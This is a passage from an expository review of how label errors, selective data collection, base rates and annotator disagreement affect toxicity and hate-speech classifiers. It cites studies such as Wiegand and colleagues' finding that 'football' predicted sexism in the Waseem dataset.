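Overall agreement with people does not reveal such a bias. When Yue and Vance had each model flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's labels matched the crowd's better than those of the open model Gemma 3 did (kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But toxicity still rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell under Gemma's and the crowd's.

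### The pattern first, the exceptions later

The formulas assume unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a large network can also *memorise*, or learn to reproduce individual labels that fit no general pattern. By 2017, researchers had shown that image classifiers could fit completely random labels without much extra training time, which raised the question of whether they learned real data the same way.

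*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) concluded that networks do not simply memorise real data. In one experiment, a small network was trained on handwritten digits for a single pass through the data, from each of 100 different starting points. It consistently got many of the real examples right and some wrong, whereas random examples differed much less in difficulty. The network was evidently learning patterns that many examples shared first, and memorising the exceptions later.

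*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) explains why models, even simple linear ones, fit correct labels before wrong ones. Each training example pulls the model towards its own label. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples dominate and pull in a consistent direction. Once the model fits them, their pull weakens and the wrong labels start to dominate.

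In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on arithmetic problems went through the same two stages. They first learned to correctly answer even the problems that had wrong training answers, with nearly 100% accuracy after 4,000 steps. Then they memorised the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly. Memorising wrong answers therefore does not always damage what a model has learned.

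Newer architectures still memorise wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in five classes of photographs to another class, such as from cat to dog. After 40 passes through the training data, a vision transformer reproduced at least 99.3% of the wrong labels.

Most current toxicity classifiers are pretrained language models that developers *fine-tune*, or train further, on labelled posts. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how three pretrained models learn to find names of people, places and organisations in text. The models learned the general pattern in the first few passes through the data, and their performance then levelled off for several more passes before they started to memorise training examples. During this plateau, 30% random noise in the labels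 lowered BERT's performance by only 0.9%. A BERT model without pretraining had no plateau.

The plateau has a drawback for rare classes, because the models also failed to learn from correct labels that were too few to form a pattern. BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare class on one dataset, and almost 50 on another, before it began to recognise the class. A few dozen correctly labelled implicit insults may therefore have no effect, especially if hundreds of similar insults are labelled "harmless".

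Models also memorise real labelling errors sooner than random ones. In *NoiseBench* (2024), which again concerns finding names in text, models memorised the errors of crowdworkers, automatic rules and language models immediately, but simulated errors late in training. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports a similar difference for images at equal noise rates. It suggests that people tend to mislabel ambiguous images, so their errors are linked to visible features that a network can learn.

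A word list's mistakes are even more regular. The list labels any text without an abusive word as harmless. This simple rule applies to most of the dataset and is usually correct, and a network can learn it in its first pass over the data. Stopping training early works well against random errors, but it would give little protection here because the model may never go through a stage in which it labels implicit abuse correctly.

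### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

Few such experiments concern toxicity. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that most research on noisy labels uses image classification. It also describes a hate speech case study in which injected noise significantly lowered the standard model's performance.

The most informative toxicity experiment is by Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*. They used Civil Comments, the news comments that Yue and Vance also studied. They kept the human labels on 46,232 comments and replaced those on another 878,620 with the predictions of networks that they had stopped training early. About 95% of these weak labels matched the human ones, and the errors depended on the text, as a real automatic labeller's would.

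A BERT classifier trained only on the human labels reached an AUC of 94.2 to 94.3%. Adding nineteen times as many weak labels left the AUC in the same range. Labelling every comment harmless would give an accuracy of about 92%, so an accuracy of 95% is only about three points better.

The result was also very sensitive to small changes in the labels. When Nanda and colleagues raised the accuracy of the weak labels from 95% to 95.5%, the gap between simply mixing the two kinds of label and using the best training method shrank from 0.6 points to 0.1. They measured AUC, not F1, so the experiment doesn't show how much a classifier with a fixed threshold would lose. They also didn't compare the effect with that of random errors at the same rate.

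The evidence on how much performance classifiers lose at known noise rates comes from tasks other than toxicity detection. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random label errors with errors made by word-list rules when classifying news by topic. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained classifiers to find language model statements that the source documents don't support.

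| Task | Kind of error | Wrong labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names (Tänzer and colleagues) | Random | 30% | 0.9% of F1 |
| News topics, English (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues) | Random | 70% | About 10% accuracy |
| News topics, Hausa (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues) | Word-list rules | 50% | Up to 35% accuracy |
| Support tickets (Khan and Misri) | Random | 10%, 20%, 40% | 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points of accuracy |
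| Support tickets (Khan and Misri) | Switched to the most easily confused answer | 20% | 7.4 points of accuracy |
| Unsupported statements (Chen and colleagues) | Random | 15% | 0.032 F1 |
| Unsupported statements (Chen and colleagues) | Taken from individual annotators | 15% | 0.025 to 0.031 F1 |

The Hausa dataset had only 2,045 training texts, so comparing its result with the one for English news is not a fair test of how the kind of error matters. The researchers' explanation is more convincing than the difference itself. They checked whether BERT's *loss*, a measure of how badly its prediction fits a label, could separate wrong labels from right ones when training stopped. It could when the errors were random, with an AUC above 0.90. The AUC was much lower for errors made by the labelling rules, which means that BERT was learning right and wrong labels at similar speeds.

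Khan and Misri's comparison is fairer because they kept the data and the error rate the same. Errors concentrated on one plausible answer reduced performance more than twice as much as scattered ones. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the test items to help choose the confusable answers, which may exaggerate the difference. A simple classifier based on word and letter sequences lost more than the pretrained model with both kinds of error (6.9 and 10.1 points), so pretraining seems to protect somewhat against wrong labels.

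In Chen and colleagues' experiment, random and human labelling errors harmed classifiers about equally, possibly because they chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each classifier. Doing so would hide any harm caused by a shift in the best threshold. A team that keeps its threshold fixed would see all of that harm.

### Random and structured errors at the same rate

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, tested the difference between independent and systematic label errors most directly, on medical images. In their theory, independent errors average out, so each additional weak label helps a little, and a classifier trained on enough of them approaches the performance of one trained on correct labels. But if a fixed labeller always makes the same mistake on the same kind of image, training on more of its labels brings the classifier closer to the labeller's behaviour,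 including its mistakes, and only gold labels can correct them.

Researchers trained classifiers to detect cancer in tissue images, using 50,000 labels from a model that was wrong on 27.2% of images. Even with up to 1,000 gold labels added, the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. When they instead flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96.

A larger classifier didn't help. Six architectures, with 8 to 89 million parameters, all levelled off at an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87, close to the labeller's 0.84. Adding weak labels to gold ones could also make the classifier worse. With 5,000 gold labels alone, the AUC was 0.970, and adding the 50,000 weak ones lowered it to 0.874. If toxicity classifiers behave the same way, a larger model trained on a word list's labels would mostly just imitate the word list more closely.

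On chest X-rays, however, random errors lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 more than the labelling model's errors did. The classifier had to recognise 15 labels, most of them for rare conditions. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random created so many false positives that they far outnumbered the few true examples of a rare condition. The labelling model could only tell normal images from abnormal ones, but even that was some evidence for most conditions.

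Toxic posts are also rare, so this exception matters. If 1% of 10,000 posts are toxic and 4% of labels flip at random, 96 toxic posts and 396 harmless ones are labeled "toxic". About four out of five "toxic" labels are then wrong. In theory, a classifier can still learn the correct ranking, but it may need far more examples than the overall error rate of 4% suggests.

### Wrong labels in the test set

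Errors in test labels leave the classifier itself unchanged, but they can mislead the team about how good it is. Random errors usually make a good classifier look worse. Let *t* be the share of truly toxic posts among those with the test label "toxic", and *u* the share among those with the label "harmless". If the errors depend only on the class, then:

measured AUC = 1/2 + (*t* − *u*) × (true AUC − 1/2)

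If 4% of a test set's labels are flipped at random and 10% of its posts are toxic, a perfect classifier would have a measured AUC of 0.86. If only 1% of the posts are toxic, its measured AUC would be 0.60. In the second case, the measured AUCs of two classifiers with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95 would differ by about 0.01. The better classifier would still score higher on average, but a team could easily mistake this real improvement for chance.

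Because their test set contained wrong source labels, Saleem and colleagues concluded that their method probably worked better than their published figures showed.

Structured errors can have the opposite effect and make progress appear where there is none, as at OffensEval 2020, if the classifier and the test labels share the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured the F1 scores of the same detectors against different versions of the test labels. The detectors included a language model with a few examples in its prompt and a smaller model that they had fine-tuned.

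| Test labels | Language model with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by people | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The language model did slightly better when tested against human labels. It seemed far ahead and close to perfect when the test labels came from a language model, apparently the same one, and fell just behind when labels were flipped at random. Chen and colleagues put the noise at 15% in all the noisy versions, but also report that the language model's labels were only 74.9% accurate, so about a quarter of those test labels were probably wrong.

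Human test labels can be wrong too. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) rechecked a hate speech dataset under its own guidelines and reports an error rate of 48.7%. It attributes this partly to unclear standards when the dataset was made and to fuzzy boundaries between the three categories. Some of these "errors" are disagreements about definitions, such as where offensive language becomes hate speech. But if even a fraction are real mistakes, a lead of one or two points on that dataset is poor evidence that one classifier is better than another.

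A hand-labelled random sample can expose the worst cases here too. In the example with 10,000 posts, annotators who read 200 of the 9,400 posts that the word-based labeller marked harmless should find eight or nine toxic ones. If only 1% of posts were toxic, and the same share of those were implicit abuse, annotators would have to read about 750 posts marked harmless for a 95% chance of finding at least one toxic post.

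## What selective collection does to a classifier

A dataset with no wrong labels can still produce a bad classifier if its posts differ from the ones the classifier will be used on. Suppose a team searches for tweets about women who commentate on football, and experts label every tweet correctly. Many of the tweets are sexist, and few are about ordinary matches, because the team didn't search for those. A classifier can do well on this dataset by treating the word "football" as a sign of abuse.

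A systematic difference between the collected examples and the posts a classifier will see in use is called *selection bias*. With *topic bias*, the toxic examples cluster around subjects that aren't toxic in themselves. With *author bias*, a few people wrote most of the toxic examples, so the classifier can learn their habits instead of what makes a post toxic. Selective collection also raises the base rate, the share of examples that are toxic, so even a good classifier has higher precision on the collected data than it will in use.

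### Football and sexism

The football example resembles a real case. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined six datasets, including the Waseem tweets that Jin and colleagues later sorted by target. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had gathered those tweets with 17 search terms, and many were about women in sport, especially female football commentators.

Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by their PMI with abuse, the same measure that the simplest model in SOLID's committee used. In the Founta dataset, almost all of the top ten were swear words or slurs. In the Waseem dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

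They then trained FastText on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. So no more than 25 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were abusive, a precision of about 7% at best.

The usual test, cross-validation, did not reveal this. With each part of the dataset taking a turn as the test set, the classifier had a respectable macro-F1 of 80.5. Removing the 17 search terms from the tweets lowered it to 76.3. Removing 25 topic words unrelated to abuse lowered it to 74.7. Even 74.7 is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 25 words from the top 100 and left any biased words further down the list.

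Other datasets had the same problem with different words. In one on antisemitism, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, and almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a set of Facebook posts, common Arabic names predicted abuse.

When a team finds only a few such words, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain them. For example, if "football" occurs in 100 abusive tweets and ten harmless ones, adding 1,890 harmless football tweets would lower the abusive share of football tweets to 5%. Yoder and colleagues similarly matched white supremacist posts with neutral and anti-racist texts on the same subjects. Adding posts this way only works for words the team has noticed, and the Waseem dataset had too many to fix.

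### One author, 1,915 tweets

One account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets in the Waseem dataset, or 99% of them. The next most prolific account wrote eight. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets.

A classifier can exploit this without usernames by learning an author's phrasing and favourite subjects. A random split hides the problem because it puts tweets by the same author in both the training and test sets. If a tenth of the tweets go into the test set, about 190 of the prolific author's racist tweets end up there, and the classifier trains on the other 1,700. Keeping all of an author's tweets on the same side of the split would prevent this, but here it would leave almost no racist tweets on the other side. Two research teams had added author information to their classifiers and reported good results, but they tested only on this dataset.

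Wiegand and colleagues propose limiting the number of posts per author. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* (Wich, Eder and colleagues, 2021) recommends ranking authors by how many posts they contributed to each class and checking the posts' dates. Posts from a few weeks may cover only the news and slang of that period.

Another kind of selection happens after release. Many Twitter datasets contain only tweet identifiers, so users have to download the texts themselves. Abusive tweets are more likely to have disappeared by then, so later users get a smaller dataset with a lower proportion of abusive tweets. Publishing anonymised texts avoids this loss but makes it harder to check for author bias.

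### Testing on another dataset

A bias found in only one dataset shouldn't help a classifier on another. Wiegand and colleagues therefore merged all kinds of abuse into one class, trained FastText on each dataset, and tested it on the other five. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the six datasets. The Wikipedia and Founta collections started from random samples and added likely abuse, while the other two started from chosen topics.

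| Trained on | Same dataset | Wikipedia | Founta | Waseem | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | – | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 87.3 | 84.7 | – | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Waseem | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | – | 55.2 |
| Facebook | 70.4 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | – |

The classifier trained on the Waseem tweets lost about 20 points or more on every other dataset. A program that labeled every post harmless would score 46 to 48 on the Wikipedia and Founta sets, so a score of 61 is only 13 to 15 points higher. The Facebook classifier lost only about one point on Wikipedia, which suggests that choosing posts by topic doesn't always make a classifier work poorly on other data.

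Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found large gaps in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They trained a multilingual model on OLID and tested it on MLMA in English, French and Arabic. Performance fell much more when the dataset changed than when the language changed. However, several other things changed along with the dataset. About a third of OLID's tweets are offensive, compared with 88% of the English MLMA test posts, and the researchers counted any MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal". They cite earlier research that attributes such losses partly to topics and partly to differing definitions. They also cite an earlier comparison of four English datasets in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points.

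Classifiers trained on synthetic data can also do worse on text from other sources. In *PersonaHate* (2026), a classifier trained on machine-written hate speech had an F1 of 89.8% on machine-written texts and 70.9% on HateXplain, a set of human-written posts. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) tested Portuguese classifiers and found that those trained on general social media abuse were "nearly blind" to hatred of minorities, while those trained on hatred of minorities did badly on general abuse.

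A good result on a second dataset is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the test can't reveal a kind of post that both datasets leave out. Classifiers trained on either the Wikipedia or the Founta set do well on the other, but Wiegand and colleagues found that about three quarters of the abusive posts in both sets contain an abusive word. A classifier that relied on such words would score well whichever set it was trained on.

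### The same comparison within one source

Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from different websites, so their results might reflect the websites more than the sampling. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) separated the two effects by drawing sets of 20,000 comments in different ways from each of two large collections, the Wikipedia comments and the news comments in Civil Comments. Some sets were random samples. Others contained only comments with words from a list of contentious topics, such as "immigration" and "feminism". For the news comments, they also made sets in which every comment mentioned Trump.

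They trained a simple word-based classifier on each set and tested it on held-out comments from the same set. The macro-F1 in the last column is calculated from their F1 scores for the two classes.

| Source and selection | Abusive comments | F1 on abusive comments | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia, topic list | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| News, random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
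| News, topic list | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |
| News, "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9 | 66.3 |

Razo and Kübler put the effect of sampling at about 1%, compared with up to 18% between Wiegand and colleagues' datasets. That understates their result, since selecting by topic lowered macro-F1 by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on the news comments. On abusive comments alone, the losses were 13.6 and 4.9 points. But their main conclusion, that source matters more than sampling, holds, because moving from Wikipedia to news comments reduced performance by 16.4 points with random selection and 12.6 with the topic list. Source here includes many differences between the collections, including how annotators labelled them.

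Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on a side finding by Wiegand and colleagues, that the datasets built around topics contained more implicit abuse. Using a list of 151 abusive words that native speakers had checked, they found almost no difference between the two kinds of Wikipedia sample, and slightly *more* explicit abuse in the topic-based news samples. The longer word list behind the original finding matched 77% of the non-abusive comments in the random Wikipedia sample, so it was a poor measure of explicit abuse.

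The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Razo and Kübler asked how hard each sample is to classify, and they always trained and tested on comments selected the same way. They left for future work whether a classifier trained on one kind of sample works on another. A classifier that flags 70% of football tweets has failed to transfer, and their results don't contradict that finding. Their results do mean that a low or high score within a dataset is weak evidence of how well the team sampled.

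### A day of random tweets

The most direct test is to run classifiers on a random sample of posts. For *HateDay*, annotators labelled 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. *HateDay* tested Perspective, publicly available classifiers and two small language models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

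Part of this drop has nothing to do with the classifiers, because average precision depends on the base rate. AUC does not, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out. The final classifier of Khatri and colleagues makes a useful example, with its recall of 92% and false positive rate of about 3%. About a quarter of their test remarks (25.6%) were sensitive:

precision = (0.256 × 0.92) / (0.256 × 0.92 + 0.744 × 0.03) = 0.91

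At a base rate of 1%, the precision would be only about 0.24, as mentioned earlier.

Average precision also falls when the base rate falls. Suppose this classifier ranks the remarks it flags in random order, followed by all the others in random order. Its average precision would be about 0.88 on the original test set and 0.17 at HateDay's base rate of 0.7%, even though it flags each kind of remark at the same rate in both cases. A fall from 40% to 9.4% could therefore come largely from the base rate. Comparing AUC on the three test sets would show how much of the fall did.

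There is also some evidence of a real mismatch between the targets of hate in academic datasets and those on Twitter. Political groups were the targets of 66% of the hate in German, the highest share for any language studied, but academic datasets seldom cover political hate. The best classifier for a language or country performed better when the targets in its academic datasets more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Performance had no significant correlation with the amount of labelled data.

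That correlation rests on only twelve data points, and differences in base rate may also explain some of it. Average precision was 42.9% for India, where 1.7% of tweets were hateful, and 12.3% for the United States, where 0.5% were. Both are about 25 times what a random ranking would score. The samples also contain few hateful tweets, with only 31 in Kenya's.

The small language models in *HateDay* date from 2024 and are outdated. In their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues labelled larger random samples from the same day and also tested GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Among the classifiers that give scores, the best average precision ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French. Hate was even rarer than in *HateDay* (the paper gives both 0.42% and 0.29% as the average), probably because the annotators followed Twitter's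 policy, which doesn't protect political groups.

Posts that were offensive but not hateful caused much of the difficulty. They made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores and often outnumbered the hateful ones. A classifier trained on a dataset with few ordinary insults has few examples from which to learn how they differ from hate speech.

### When the best classifier depends on the test set

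Changing the base rate can also affect which classifier looks best. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts that Polish users had sent to chatbots. Annotators checked every prompt that at least one classifier had flagged.

| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, smaller version | 2.8% | 78% | 6 |
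| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.9% | 32% | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% | 14% | 93 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 19.4% | 11% | 172 |

*Baszta* (2026), a report on another Polish classifier, explains why its own comparison gives a different ranking. One of its test sets is 43.7% harmful and the other is entirely harmful. On such sets, a classifier that flags many texts has high recall, and its false alarms do little to lower its precision. For example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 17% false positive rate would have 80% precision on the first set.

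Neither ranking settles which classifier is better. Nobody labelled the prompts that no classifier had flagged, so Wróbel and colleagues couldn't measure recall on user prompts. They did find that changing the smaller Bielik Guard's threshold raised its precision on user prompts from 67% to 78% but lowered its recall on a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts from 70% to 56%. The classifiers also cover different harms, although annotators judged each one by its own definition. A team choosing between them would need to know how common harmful prompts are in its traffic, and how bad it is to miss one compared with raising a false alarm.

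### Weighting posts by their chance of selection

If a team knows how likely each post was to enter the dataset, it can correct for unequal chances by weighting each labelled post by one divided by its probability of selection. A post with a 1% chance of selection then represents 100 posts in the stream.

In a hypothetical stream of 100,000 posts, 10,000 contain a word from an offensive word list. A team labels 1,000 of these and 900 of the other 90,000. The selection probabilities are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so the weights are 10 and 100. Annotators find 300 toxic posts among the 1,000 with a listed word and nine among the 900 without one.

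| | Labelled toxic posts | Weight | Estimated toxic posts in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Without a listed word | 9 | 100 | 900 |

The raw dataset is 16% toxic, and only 3% of its toxic posts lack a listed word. After weighting, the estimated base rate is 3.9%, and 23% of toxic posts lack a listed word. The team can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a post without a listed word counts ten times as much as one on a post with a listed word.

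The correction relies on only nine posts, so from sampling error alone, the true number of toxic posts without a listed word could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700. Weighting also does not make the nine posts more varied, so a large model may memorise them.

If the team had labelled only posts with a listed word, weighting would have no effect. Every post in the dataset would have the same weight, and the estimate would be 3,000 toxic posts. The other 900 toxic posts would have a selection probability of zero, so the dataset would contain no labelled examples of them to weight.

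One of the samples in Tonneau and colleagues' audit has this property. Besides their random tweets, they drew 15,000 tweets per language with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares each had received within ten minutes. Tweets with no reactions could not be selected, and 66.9% of hateful tweets had none. The researchers therefore used the random tweets to estimate how common hate is. They used the engagement-weighted sample to estimate how much of the engagement with hate moderators could prevent, because tweets without engagement don't affect that estimate.

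### Adjusting scores for a new base rate

Often nobody recorded the selection probabilities, but a team may still know the base rates of its dataset and of its stream. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the dataset, the team can convert them. Let *b*₁ be the base rate in the dataset and *b*₂ the base rate in the stream, and let odds be a probability divided by one minus that probability:

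new odds = old odds × (*b*₂ / (1 − *b*₂)) / (*b*₁ / (1 − *b*₁))

If a classifier trained on data that is 25.6% toxic gives a post a score of 0.9, the odds that the post is toxic are 9 to 1. If only 1% of the stream is toxic, those odds fall to about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%. The team would have to raise its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.97 to flag only posts that are more likely toxic than not.

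The formula assumes that toxic and harmless posts in the dataset each resemble their counterparts in the stream, and that only the proportions differ. Topic bias violates this assumption. Suppose a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets, 35.3% of which are abusive, scores a harmless football tweet at 0.95 and a politely worded insult at 0.30. At a base rate of 1%, the adjusted probabilities are 26% and 0.8%. The classifier now flags neither, which removes one false alarm, but the football tweet still ranks far above the insult. The adjustment never changes the order of the posts, so it can't improve average precision on the stream.

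The team also has to find out the new base rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns language models that look for faults in automated transactions, describes a standard way to estimate it from the share of cases a detector flags. In the notation used for precision, with *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

base rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If Khatri and colleagues' classifier flagged 3.9% of a stream, the estimated base rate would be (0.039 − 0.03) / (0.92 − 0.03), or about 1%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the error rates, which the team measured on other data. If the false positive rate on this stream were 3.5% instead of 3%, the base rate would be less than half as high. A detector that flags nothing gives no information about the base rate. *Catching One in Five* describes a case where the detector found no faults, and concludes that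 only independent human labels could show how many there were. Likewise, if a toxicity classifier never flags a certain kind of implicit abuse, its output can't be used to estimate how common that kind is.

A team has to collect and label new posts to supply the missing ones, and it should keep the old posts in the training set when it adds them. When Ren and colleagues continued training their OLID classifier on up to 500 posts from the second dataset, its performance on OLID fell four to nine times as much as when they trained on both datasets together. Joint training lowered performance on OLID by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised it on the second dataset by 8.1 to 42.6 points.

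## Annotator disagreement and errors that fall on particular groups

Careful annotators often disagree about toxicity, even though the idea of label noise assumes they would agree. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a sarcastic news comment about a man who was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. Five Americans who identified as neither African American nor LGBTQ all rated it toxic, while none of five African American annotators did. Whether either group made a mistake depends on what the labels are for.

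### One standard or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two purposes of annotation. In *prescriptive* annotation, every annotator applies the same written definition of toxicity, even if they disagree with it. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset records how those opinions vary.

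One argument for a written standard is that a platform has to apply the same rules to everyone, so it needs training labels that follow those rules rather than each annotator's mood. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. People who think a written standard is unfair can also read it and challenge it. When two annotators disagree, the team can use the standard to find out whether one of them misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap.

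The case for recording opinions is that many posts have no correct label apart from how people react to them. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by whether it would make people leave a discussion, and different people leave over different things. With a record of opinions, a team can separate the posts that nearly everyone condemns from those that divide readers, and estimate how many users would object to a removal. A single standard favours one side when readers are divided, and the people it affects most may have had no part in writing it.

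"Noise" means different things in prescriptive and descriptive data. In prescriptive data, where annotators apply a written standard, a label is wrong if it departs from the standard, even if every annotator chose it. In descriptive data, which records annotators' opinions, a label is wrong only if it misreports what the annotator thought, for example because they misread the post or clicked at random. A lone dissenting label is suspicious in prescriptive data, but it may be the most informative label in descriptive data.

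Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions affect the labels. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

These annotators agreed on 73.9% of tweets, but given how often they used each label, they would have agreed on about 67% by chance. The detailed guidelines made people consistent, but annotators can all apply a bad rule in the same way.

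The middle row is the most awkward for existing datasets. Annotators with a short definition disagreed as much as those with none, and the tweets they disagreed on were not systematically different. A team that hands out a one-paragraph definition may believe it is enforcing a standard when it is really collecting a few people's opinions. Many teams then reduce those opinions to a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that 48 datasets settle disagreements by simple majority, 27 bring in additional annotators and eight hold meetings. More than half of the datasets give no information about who the annotators were.

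### How labels vary with the annotator

Most datasets have three to five labels per text, too few to show how opinion is distributed. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They aimed for equal numbers of annotators from four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the annotator answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, so the category is much broader than toxicity.

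Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 annotators who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. These checks are based on behaviour rather than opinions, so they don't penalise anyone for an unusual view, but they also can't catch an attentive annotator who misread something. The researchers acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure". In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34%. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. Careless clicking can't easily explain this, because random mistakes mostly cancel out in a majority vote of 104 people. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, so treating the crowd's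 labels as a noisy version of the experts' would misdescribe the problem.

Annotators' beliefs can affect their ratings more than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five were in African American English and five had swear words. Participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes, and their scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with how racist they found the anti-Black posts, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Race made a smaller difference. On average, Black participants rated the same posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

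The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. Racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in participants' ratings of how racist these posts were, and Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in their ratings of how offensive the posts were. Only about 83 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But in a second study, with 571 posts and six annotators per post, conservatives rated African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

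Goyal and colleagues compared identity groups on a larger scale. Three pools of annotators rated 25,500 news comments: one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool with neither identity. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. On average, the LGBTQ pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were about 4% higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool's were not significantly different. But for threats, the African American pool's odds were 40% higher.

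The average differences between pools were small, but individual comments showed larger differences in both directions. The African American and control pools' mean ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools' ratings were that far apart equally often. Some of these gaps are due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment typically vary by 0.8 points, two pools of five annotators from the same population would be at least one point apart on about 5% of comments. But 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those with no gap, and individual cases look like real differences of judgement. For example, all five LGBTQ annotators, but none of the control annotators, rated as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

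These differences carry over to classifiers. Goyal and colleagues trained the same language model on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, the set of difficult test cases, the model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool's model, 0.709 for the African American pool's and 0.664 for Perspective. On ordinary news comments labeled by a general crowd, the LGBTQ pool's model had the lowest AUC, 0.869. That could mean it was a worse classifier or that it applied a different standard from the crowd's, and the AUC can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

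Newer studies differ on how well demographics explain disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarised ratings. In *Who and What?* (2026), however, the only annotator characteristics whose effect held up in all three splits of the data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the specific post and whether they wanted it removed. This is close to circular, since someone who wants a post removed has nearly said it is toxic. Still, it suggests that knowing annotators' age or race is a poor substitute for asking them about the post.

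One response is to recruit annotators from the groups that toxic posts target. *ModelCitizens* (2025) contains 40,000 ratings of posts about eight groups, and half of the ratings come from members of the group discussed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing people into insiders and outsiders misses disagreements within a community, such as those over reclaimed slurs. Recruiting from affected groups is still worthwhile, but one member's label can't represent the whole group's opinion.

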